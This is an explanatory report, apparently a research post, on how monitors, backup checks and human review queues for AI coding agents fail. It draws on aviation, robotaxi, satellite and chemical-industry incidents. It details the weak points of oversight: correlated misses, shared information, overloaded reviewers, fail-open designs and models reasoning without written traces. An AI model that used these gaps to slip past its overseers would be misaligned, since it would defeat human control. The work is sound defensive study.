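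The protection from such a sequence depends on which cases reach the later layers. A later layer that sees only what the probes flagged can dismiss false alarms but cannot find anything the probes missed. Suppose the probes catch 80% of serious incidents, and the reviewing model and the people each recognise 90% of those that reach them. The system then catches only about 65%, a lower rate than any of its layers. If every layer examined all the activity, one could catch what another missed. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, and these audits can reveal incidents that no layer flagged if they include some of the unflagged activity.

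Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. This includes work on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

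A monitor that reads a model's internal activity could be useful as a second safeguard even if it scored worse overall than the first, provided it missed different cases. It uses different information from a monitor that reads the model's words, so it may notice a plan that the model never writes down. Whether it does so often enough depends on its conditional miss rate, which is how often it misses cases that the first safeguard has also missed. This can't be inferred from its overall reliability.

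The need for this second safeguard may be growing. Lindsey worries that monitors which read only a model's output and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the first monitor catches fewer problems, a backup that was adequate for older models would receive more cases, and perhaps harder ones, even if neither monitor had changed.

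Human review is often the last layer. When OpenAI's systems detect a ChatGPT user who is planning to hurt other people, a small trained team reviews the conversation. The reviewers can ban the account, and the company may contact the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In a later description of its policy on violence, OpenAI says users can appeal its decisions. Successful appeals help it find harmless users banned by mistake, but they don't help it find real threats that reviewers dismissed, because nobody appeals those decisions. People approved many dangerous actions in experiments, so a company also needs to recheck a sample of the cases its reviewers dismissed.

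Outsiders may eventually be able to check some of these layers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing measures of how well it oversees its AI agents and plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. With that access, evaluators could run the backup monitors on incidents that the first safeguard missed and publish how many the monitors caught.

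## Four incidents in which the fallback fell short

When a fallback fails in public, regulators and investigators can make its operator explain what happened at each step. They have done this for a British air traffic system, a fleet of robotaxis, a Japanese space telescope and a driverless car. In one case the backup stopped along with the primary system, in another the backup had too few people, and in the other two the action meant to be safe caused the harm.

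### One flight plan and two shutdowns

At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, an airline's plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris reached NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. It was a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation. A NATS computer system picks out the British part of each route and passes it to the controllers. About 20 seconds after the plan arrived, the system and its backup had both shut down.

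A three-letter code shared by two places caused the failure. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software was searching for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville, in France, whose code is DVL. That code did appear in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake, in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave the UK long before entering it.

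The system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that no false information could reach a controller. It failed closed, as its designers intended. The secondary system took over immediately, received the same plan, ran the same search and disconnected itself too.

The secondary had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on identical hardware. It was a failover, which NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and broken connections. The first three of the five steps a fallback depends on worked: the secondary detected the fault, took over the work and was available. It could not do the job, because a flight plan that stopped one copy of the software would also stop the other.

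Staff could also type in flight plans by hand, a fallback that did use a different mechanism. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals where staff normally corrected the few plans that the automatic system rejected. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' system already held data for the next four hours of flights, but this became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height. Staff therefore concentrated on updating the data for flights already in the air, while NATS and Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, reduced the number of new flights.

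| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both automatic systems stop |
| 10:43 | NATS first formally contacts Eurocontrol |
| 11:00 | Limit of 360 flights an hour in UK airspace |
| 12:20 | Limit of 60 |
| 13:00 | Limit of 30 |
| 14:32 | Automatic processing works again |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | The last limit ends |

This protected safety, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. According to NATS, about 75% of planned flights still operated. But the Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people, many of them for days, and the review panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. An AI company whose safe mode stops every agent also accepts disruption to protect safety, and it can estimate the cost of a six-hour stop in advance.

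The outage lasted six hours partly because the switch that delivers flight plans kept each plan at the front of its queue until the processing system confirmed that it had finished processing the plan. The system never finished processing this one, so whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the same plan again and caused another shutdown. A coding tool could get into the same loop if a command crashed its monitor and the tool resubmitted the command after each restart.

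Help also came slowly. The engineers on site each covered 50 to 60 systems. Nobody could do a full restart remotely, and the specialist, who was on call at home because of the holiday, took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS brought in its design expert after more than three hours and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, after more than four. The company estimates it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call.

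Before the failure, the system had processed over 15 million flight plans in five years without causing a delay. NATS had foreseen duplicate codes and asked for software that could handle them, but the manufacturer missed that logic when it wrote the software. NATS says its formal tests did not include the combination that caused the failure because it required six attributes and was extremely difficult to predict. The review panel replied that it would have expected the two companies to check that a written requirement was in the software.

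Testers could have found the weakness in the backup without predicting this flight. Any input that shut down the primary would also have shut down the secondary, so sending one deliberately broken plan through both would have revealed it. The 15 million successful plans are good evidence that the primary rarely failed, but they are not evidence of whether the secondary could survive a plan that the primary could not.

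NATS immediately added filters to keep such plans away from the system and corrected the software on the night of 18 September. The panel also wanted a way to set aside a plan that causes a shutdown. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and Frequentis Comsoft warned that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. These difficulties are real, but they did not persuade the panel. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the secondary from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary.

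NATS calculated that about 200 extra typists, costing £10.75 million a year, could replace 80% of the automatic capacity but would make more errors. The panel accepted that hiring them was not justified. It recommended that NATS review where it uses different software in its backups, have suitably skilled engineers on site when traffic is heavy, and rehearse major failures regularly with airlines and airports.

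### A fleet that asked for help at the same time

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses escalation in much the way many AI companies plan to. When one of its cars is uncertain, it can send a remote worker a request to confirm what it should do, and it waits for the reply. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to the state's regulators, Waymo (2026) says these requests caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to get the cars parked or back to their depots.

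Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car then drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars. It also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, however, points out that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

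The cars detected their own uncertainty and correctly passed the question on, but the remote assistants who should have answered were busy with other cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all of them had worked only on the cars in the blackout, each would have had about twelve to look after.

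*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the first overload produced a second. Emergency dispatchers, who already had 40% more calls than usual, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. An ambulance crew dispatched at 5:14 p.m. found a disabled Waymo car blocking the way, and staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Other Waymo cars got in the way of fire crews at two fires, and one delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

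Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo said at the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's forecasts for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. The city's records support Koopman's view, since firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., three and a half hours before the suspension, already had to move a Waymo car out of the way.

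An earlier suspension would also have helped because clearing a fleet takes time. Most of the incident reports the city received came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Waymo had begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had also lost power. The blackout was therefore a common cause that created the demand and made the response harder.

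In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts first suggested that the blackout had cut the mobile phone service that connects the cars to remote staff. Waymo instead attributes the delays to the backlog. A second network would help with a lost connection but not with a shortage of people. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises a further possibility, that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays grow faster than the shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping them in the wrong order might free none of them.

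Smith also questions whether stopping was safe. When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard needs to set a minimum level of safety for this state. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably still depends on a person to make it safe.

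Waymo had some evidence that its method worked, because it had coped with smaller outages. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its fleet's early days and had not adapted them to the fleet's present size. Problems with the hotline had already appeared during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

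A group of human reviewers sized for an average day can keep up if requests arrive independently. But cars running the same software in the same blackout request help at the same time, and coding agents would too. If an update made a monitor slightly more cautious, thousands of agents might escalate within minutes, much as Amazon's web servers all queried one database when their caches failed. Small outages do not reveal this problem because they produce only a few requests at a time, which the reviewers answer promptly.

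Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the same information and removes much of the need for requests. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This is a sensible way to handle a thousand identical requests, but it removes a human check, so the shared answer has to be right. Waymo told the city that it had also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by priority. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," a Waymo manager said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

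In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that a remedy for blackouts was not enough and that regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them.

Events in 2026 support the broader demand. On the Fourth of July, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, cars caused jams during a storm when they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither event had much to do with dark signals, but a car that cannot continue for any reason still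 tends to stop where it is.

Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after its cars had several times driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It happened again when three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101, and California barred the company from freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

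In the blackout, the cars detected their own uncertainty and requested help, so more remote staff would have shortened the queues in December 2025. More staff would do little for a car that drives past a closure sign, because it has probably not detected a problem and so won't request help.

### A safe mode that made the spin worse

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, about five weeks after its launch. Its control system had wrongly calculated that the satellite was turning slowly. The system used the reaction wheels, heavy wheels whose spin turns the satellite the other way, to counter this rotation, which made the satellite start turning.

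At this stage Hitomi was rotating at only about 20 degrees an hour, which its safe mode, called safe hold, should easily have corrected, according to Spaceflight101's *Japanese Hitomi X-Ray Observatory declared Lost, Post-Mortem Investigation begins*. But momentum built up in the wheels, and the magnetic devices that should have removed it could not. A few hours later, with the wheels near their limit, Hitomi's computers switched to safe hold.

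Safe hold fires small thrusters to steady the satellite and point its solar panels at the sun. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* explains that a bad thruster setting made the thrusters speed up the satellite's spin. The solar panels and other parts then broke off.

Controllers had changed the thruster settings on 28 February because Hitomi had extended a 6.3-metre structure that held one of its instruments. This shifted the satellite's centre of mass, so the old settings no longer suited it. The new settings were wrong, and the team had sent them without proper testing. The error went unnoticed for nearly four weeks, until safe hold relied on those settings. A simulation on the ground before the upload could have revealed it without risk to the satellite.

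The wrong setting made the fourth step, doing the job, fail, but the first step had also gone badly. Hitomi's star tracker, a camera that works out where the satellite is pointing, could have corrected the false reading, but the control system was rejecting its data. According to Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory*, the designers wanted to avoid unnecessary interruptions, so they left people on the ground to decide whether a long series of rejections called for safe hold, instead of triggering it automatically. Signs of trouble reached ground stations on three passes, but nobody responded because the staff had no specific instructions for this signal.

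A sun sensor could also have contradicted the false reading. The Register (2016) reports that the designers ignored its data because its field of view was only 20 degrees and they feared false alarms. Each choice made sense for a satellite with observations to complete, but together they left the satellite relying on one faulty measurement until the wheels were almost at their limit.

However, a more sensitive trigger might not have saved Hitomi. It would have started safe hold earlier, while the spin was slower, but with the same wrong thruster settings. The best chance was probably for someone on the ground to notice and correct the false reading before the thrusters fired.

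After losing its Hitomi telescope, the Japanese space agency JAXA set up an emergency headquarters to investigate the loss and consider measures for future operations (*Hitomi Experience Report*, 2016). JAXA launched a replacement telescope, XRISM, in September 2023.

### A pull-over manoeuvre with a pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

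Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to move out of traffic. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them. The investigators concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

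The handover to the fallback was therefore quick, and the car carried out the manoeuvre it had selected. It failed at the first step, when it detected a fault but misidentified the type. Cruise had a great deal of experience with pulling over, because robotaxis do it at the end of every ride, but almost all of that experience came from cars with nobody underneath.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay in place after a collision of this type. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

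Two years later, Waymo's cars caused the opposite problem in the same city by staying where they were when they should have moved out of the way. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but when a person may be under the car, stopping is far safer than moving. So a designer who picks one "safe" action for every fault will get some cases wrong.

Coding agents pose the same difficulty. Stopping an agent halfway through a database migration can do harm, but if the agent is sending private data to a stranger, letting it finish tidily makes things worse. A safe mode needs a way to distinguish these situations, preferably without relying on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

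### Testing in the state that calls on the fallback

All four operators had a fallback that worked for some version of the problem. NATS could survive a broken machine, Waymo's staff could handle a small blackout, and Cruise's cars could pull over after a minor side impact. These fallbacks would have passed a test in those easier conditions. Hitomi's safe hold would also have passed until the end of February, after which it needed settings that matched the satellite's new shape.

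The easiest useful test depends on the weakness. To check for shared logic, a developer can copy the broken-plan test and send the backup an input that crashes the primary monitor, which takes minutes. Testing for simultaneous demand takes more work, because many agents have to escalate within the same few minutes while real people answer. A rehearsal with ten agents would be too small to reveal the problem, like the smaller outages Waymo had experienced.

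Any change to a fallback's settings, or to the system it protects, is a reason to test the fallback again, even if no test is scheduled. Hitomi's safe hold became dangerous on the day controllers changed the settings, so even a perfect test a week earlier would not have revealed the problem. An AI company changes its fallback whenever it edits the backup monitor's instructions, its list of permitted tools or the model it runs on. It can also make the fallback unsuitable by changing the agent, just as Hitomi's new structure made the old thruster settings unsuitable.

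A fallback can run on separate software and still rely on the same faulty information as the primary system. Cruise's car based its response on the same incorrect assessment of the collision that had made the situation dangerous. A backup monitor likewise repeats the primary monitor's mistakes if it reads the primary's summary of a session instead of the session itself. Testers can check for this by introducing an error into the primary's assessment, for example that a production database is a disposable copy, and seeing whether the backup repeats it.

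### Why incident reports cannot give failure rates

Like the earlier studies of software failures and damaged files, these investigations began after something went wrong, so they leave out the times the fallback worked. No regulator would have appointed a panel if the secondary system at NATS had taken over smoothly after a power fault.

Waymo's figures don't give a failure rate for its fallback. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals gives 23%, but that isn't the rate at which cars got stuck, because Waymo says many of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and a car could stop more than once. Dividing the 63 retrievals by the 829 cars gives 7.6%, but some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, as Waymo wanted. The stops also weren't separate trials, because they shared one blackout and one overloaded team. 20 December therefore counts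 as a single demand when judging whether the escalation system can handle a large power cut.

The people best placed to record a failure are often busy dealing with it. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six reported the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes the disruption to its own services was greatly undercounted, because employees put running those services ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city's records contain at least four.

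Operators also have reasons to say little. When state regulators asked Waymo in January 2026 how many cars had stalled, it declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figures three weeks later. Cruise's first public statements described the collision but left out the dragging, so anyone who relied on them would not have recorded the fallback's part in the accident.

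To calculate how often Waymo's human fallback fails, an outsider would need records of every request for confirmation and how long each car waited, including during the smaller outages that went well. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car.

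## How much protection to count on from a fallback

A company that puts a backup behind its primary monitor can estimate how many dangerous actions will still get through:

expected harm = dangerous cases × primary's miss rate × fallback's failure rate given that miss

The last term is the easiest to get wrong. It covers every way the fallback can fail once the primary defence has missed something, but an ordinary test of the fallback measures only one of them.

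### A yearly budget for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a year and the monitor misses 10% of them, leaving 100 for the backup monitor to catch. Tested on its own, the backup also misses 10% of dangerous actions, so the company might expect ten a year to get past both.

A better estimate includes three ways to fail. The trigger doesn't pass on 5% of the missed actions. The backup is offline 3% of the time, roughly the maintenance downtime that Grant and colleagues found for emergency generators. And it misses half of the actions that reach it, as one AI judge did with another's misses in Yang's study. The fallback's failure rate is then

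1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.50 ≈ 0.54

About 54 dangerous actions a year get through, more than five times the first estimate. The fallback reduces the harm by a factor of 1.9 instead of the factor of 10 the company had counted on.

If the company will accept at most 20 missed actions a year, the primary can miss at most 20 / (1,000 × 0.54), or about 3.7%. The first estimate would have allowed it to miss 20%. Even 3.7% is probably too high, because improving the primary tends to eliminate its easier misses first, which leaves the backup with a harder mix. If the backup's conditional miss rate rises to 70% as a result, about 26 actions get through both layers, and the primary's miss rate has to fall to 2.8% to stay within the limit.

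The 5% for the trigger is realistic only if the backup checks nearly everything the primary approves, because a wrong approval raises no error. If the backup checks only a random tenth of the approved actions, it skips about 90 of the primary's 100 misses, and about 95 get through in total.

The uncertainty in the conditional miss rate matters more than the uncertainty in the other two figures. Yang's data for that pair of judges are consistent with a rate from about 36% to 63%, which gives a range of 41 to 66 actions a year. A company should report the range, since the low end would meet a limit of 50 and the high end would exceed it.

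The formula also counts a deleted scratch folder the same as a deleted customer database. Separate budgets for different kinds of harm avoid this and let each kind have its own limit and miss rates.

### Sizing a human fallback

When the fallback is a person, the budget also depends on how many cases arrive at once. Twenty reviewers who take three minutes per case can clear 400 an hour. If 1,000 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by 600 an hour. A case that arrives at the end of the first hour has 600 others ahead of it and waits 90 minutes. One that arrives at the end of the second hour waits three hours.

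*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of software teams that use coding agents, tracks escalations in the same way. Each period's backlog is the previous period's backlog plus new arrivals minus the cases people clear, and it cannot fall below zero. The backlog therefore persists after a short surge ends. If arrivals drop to 100 an hour after the first hour, the reviewers still need two more hours to catch up.

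If a fleet of agents takes 100,000 harmless actions an hour, a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of them sends reviewers 1,000 false alarms an hour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats the capacity of the review queue as part of choosing the monitor's threshold. With 20 reviewers, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.4%, or 400 an hour, and lower still to leave time for real problems.

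Reviewers also need spare capacity. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes an architecture for controlling AI agents, models escalation with a standard queueing formula in which cases arrive at random and some take longer than others. For the 20 reviewers, the formula gives an average wait of under a minute at 360 cases an hour, just over two minutes at 380 and about 14 minutes at 396. Above 400, the wait grows without limit. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, so it underestimates the wait when many agents hit the same problem at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

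Besanson compares the wait for a person's review with how long someone has to undo the action. If the action runs while its case is in the queue, a review after that time comes too late to help. If the tool holds the action until a person answers, the delay slows work but does not let the action through.

A company has to decide in advance what happens to the cases its reviewers cannot reach. Suppose a one-hour surge brings 1,000 escalations, 20 of them dangerous, and reviewers refuse half of the dangerous actions they see.

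| What happens to the excess | Dangerous actions that run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cases wait for a reviewer | 10 | The last cases wait 90 minutes |
| The tool fails open | 16 | 600 actions run without review |
| The tool fails closed | 4 | 588 harmless actions blocked |
| The agents slow down | 10 | Agents work at 40% of normal speed |

Failing open is the worst choice for safety because the check allows everything when reviewers are busy. Besanson rules it out, and its design instead denies any action that nobody can review in time. This is the safest option in the table, but the count doesn't include what the agents do next. If they resubmit the 588 harmless actions, the reviewers face a second surge.

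Slowing the agents is often the better compromise. Suppose the 1,000 cases an hour come from 167 agents that each escalate once per ten minutes of work. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, it can have only one case in the queue, so the backlog can't keep growing. The wait for an answer settles at about 15 minutes, and each agent works for ten minutes out of every 25. The backlog grows by 600 cases an hour only if agents do other work or start new sessions while their earlier cases wait.

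*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, proposes handling a flood of escalations by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope reduces the number of cases, but adding a second approver cuts the team's capacity to 200 cases an hour, because two people now spend three minutes on each case.

Sending more cases to people may also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case until reliability reaches 20%. The cases were 125 coding-agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. When the reviewer's limit was 25 cases, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42%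 through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

Turan's best escalation rate is below 100% because of the reviewer fatigue Turan assumed, and nobody has fitted that fatigue curve to real reviewers. The evidence from people is mixed. Anthropic's testers became less strict as they saw more prompts, but Yan's participants were no stricter when they saw fewer, perhaps because their sessions were too short to show much fatigue.

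*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review them, and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails. The review queue may even look healthy, because reviewers clear cases faster when they stop reading them. If the average review falls from three minutes to twenty seconds during a surge, the apparent capacity rises from 400 cases an hour to 3,600, but the company should stop counting those reviews as protection.

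### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a company claims its fallback fails on no more than 1% of demands. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the fallback passes all n tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Thirty tests without a failure support a claim that the fallback fails at most 10% of the time, and 300 support a claim of at most 1%. If one test fails, the 1% claim requires about 470 tests. If the company fixes the fault behind a failure, it should start counting again, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the system.

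Exposing a weak fallback takes far fewer tests than showing that a fallback is reliable. The fallback in the budget fails on 54% of demands, so it has only a 2% chance of passing five realistic tests in a row. A company that has never tested its fallback under realistic conditions can learn a lot in an afternoon, even if it needs months to justify a strong claim about reliability.

Only dangerous commands that the primary has missed count towards the 300, because the conditional miss rate is measured on those alone. If the primary misses 10% of dangerous commands, collecting 300 misses takes about 3,000 of them. Tests of a backup that is online and lightly loaded also leave out its downtime and any fault that appears only under heavy load.

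The tests must also be independent. If a developer writes 30 dangerous commands and produces ten slightly reworded versions of each, the versions of one command will probably pass or fail together. The 300 tests then provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the upper limit they support for the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 1%. Running 300 cases through one simulated outage has the same weakness, because the cases share one set of servers, one network fault and one team of reviewers.

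A company can test each step of the fallback separately. It can check the handover 300 times in an hour with harmless commands, provided that it varies the faults and the load. To test the fallback's judgement, it needs a collection of dangerous commands that the primary defence missed, which is hard to build. The company then has to combine the failure rates of the steps, as in the budget, and it still needs some full rehearsals to find faults that arise between steps.

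### How the process industry limits the credit

Chemical companies were also tempted to multiply optimistic numbers, and they developed rules against it. Their method, layer of protection analysis, dates from the 1990s. According to Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, developed it with several companies, including Dow.

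An analyst starts with one accident, such as petrol overflowing from a storage tank, and estimates how often each possible cause would lead to it if nothing intervened. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand and compares the result with a target. In Chambers's example, staff fill a tank 50 times a year and open the wrong valves once in 200 attempts, so this mistake alone could cause an overflow every four years. An alarm that fails on one demand in ten would reduce that to one overflow every 40 years.

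UK fuel depots adopted the method after a tank at Buncefield overflowed in December 2005 and the vapour exploded. Specialists from industry and the regulator then wrote detailed rules, published in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Under these rules, a layer gets credit only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer can detect the danger, work out what to do and act in time without help from any other layer. An alarm therefore gets credit only when combined with a person who responds to it and a valve that person can close.

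Analysts must assume that an alarm and the person who answers it will fail at least one in ten times they are needed, however reliable the sensor, unless the whole arrangement meets a demanding safety standard. According to the guidance, analysts should also consider a higher failure rate if operators are short of time, and performance may get worse in an emergency. Even if the arrangement meets the standard, analysts cannot claim a failure rate of one in 100 or lower if it relies on a person.

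In the simplest form of the analysis, two layers are independent only if they share no sensor, valve or operator. Otherwise they count as one layer. If an operator's mistake caused the problem, the analyst cannot assume that the same operator will respond correctly to the alarm.

The guidance is just as strict about people who check each other's work. The analyst has to explain why the checker would notice an error the first person missed. A checker who relies on the same faulty information as the first person will make the same mistake, so the check has no benefit. If the analyst is in doubt, "no claims should be made for risk reduction due to checking."

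Many AI fallbacks would lose their credit under these rules. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary of a command relies on the same information source as the agent. A user who gave the agent a careless instruction is poorly placed to approve what it does next. Two AI judges might share no hardware, but if they miss many of the same problems, there is no good reason to expect the second to notice what the first did not.

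The rules also require the analyst to add up the risk from all the causes. Chambers has seen many studies that considered a single cause or counted only the worst one, although a typical accident has three to five credible causes. A coding agent might do damage because it misunderstood a request, because it followed instructions hidden in a web page, or because the user asked for something harmful by mistake. If each cause leaves 15 harmful actions a year, each is within a limit of 20, but the total is 45.

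### Round numbers in practice

Analysts using the method have still made optimistic estimates. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel depots had submitted to the UK regulator. Analysts usually assigned operators and equipment a failure probability of 0.1, copied from the standard without evidence from the site. Many analyses did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. Only one of the 15 tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

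One company reduced its estimated risk by a factor of five for staff training and by a further factor of two for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues considered neither reduction appropriate. Without them, the estimated risk would be ten times higher. The reviewers had only the submitted papers, so they may have misjudged some sites. They also thought that most of the analyses, despite their faults, had sensibly recommended better protection systems.

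The 0.1 in the standard limits how much credit an analyst may claim, but these companies treated it as a typical value. An AI company that did the same would enter 0.1 for its backup monitor and expect ten harmful actions a year. This is the same mistake as using the monitor's ordinary test score.

Part of the trouble is that the method gives only order-of-magnitude estimates, according to *LOPA and Human Reliability* (2010). The paper also reports that some companies give human responses no credit at all, partly because human error is so hard to measure. Crediting the fallback in the budget with a factor of ten would be far too generous, but giving it no credit would ignore the 46 harmful actions it stops each year.

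Many industrial layers are also only partly independent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent because they share only electricity, compressed air or cooling water. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that treating such layers as independent may be too optimistic, while disregarding them is pessimistic. AI developers can use the conditional miss rate to give a partly dependent backup partial credit. But the rate has to be measured, and a company that hasn't measured it has no good reason to pick a number between 0.1 and 1.

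### What to do about a weak fallback

The budget makes it possible to compare remedies before paying for them.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through each year |
|---|---|
| No fallback | 100 |
| Fallback as in the budget | 54 |
| Trigger never fails and backup is never offline | 50 |
| Primary misses 5% instead of 10% | 27 |
| Agent attempts half as many dangerous actions | 27 |
| Backup of a different kind, with a 12% conditional miss rate | 19 |

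**Running the fallback all the time** stops only four more harmful actions a year here, even if the tool also blocks actions while the backup is offline. The trigger can't fail because the backup reads every action, and downtime lets nothing through, but most of the failures are errors of judgement. Constant use also produces the records needed to measure the conditional miss rate.

**Improving the primary** reduces harm even when the fallback is unavailable, and it requires no assumption about independence. In the table, halving the primary's miss rate halves the harm, provided the remaining misses are no harder for the backup to catch. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 5% may be easy for a new monitor but very hard for one that developers have refined for years.

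**A different kind of check** gives the largest improvement in the table and is the only single change that meets the limit of 20. The 12% is the share of the Opus judge's misses that Yang's rule list also missed. The plausible range for that share is 5% to 23%, which would let through 12 to 29 harmful actions. If the list missed 53%, as it did on unfamiliar cloud and database work, 57 would get through, slightly more than with the original backup. Yang therefore recommends choosing checks that work in different ways and then measuring the whole combination. In Yang's data, the rule list and four AI judges together missed only 2 of 560 dangerous actions.

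Adding checks also adds false alarms, because any one check can stop a harmless action. Two monitors that each block 4% of harmless actions could together block up to 8%. So a company comparing combinations of checks needs to set a limit on interrupted work as well as on harm.

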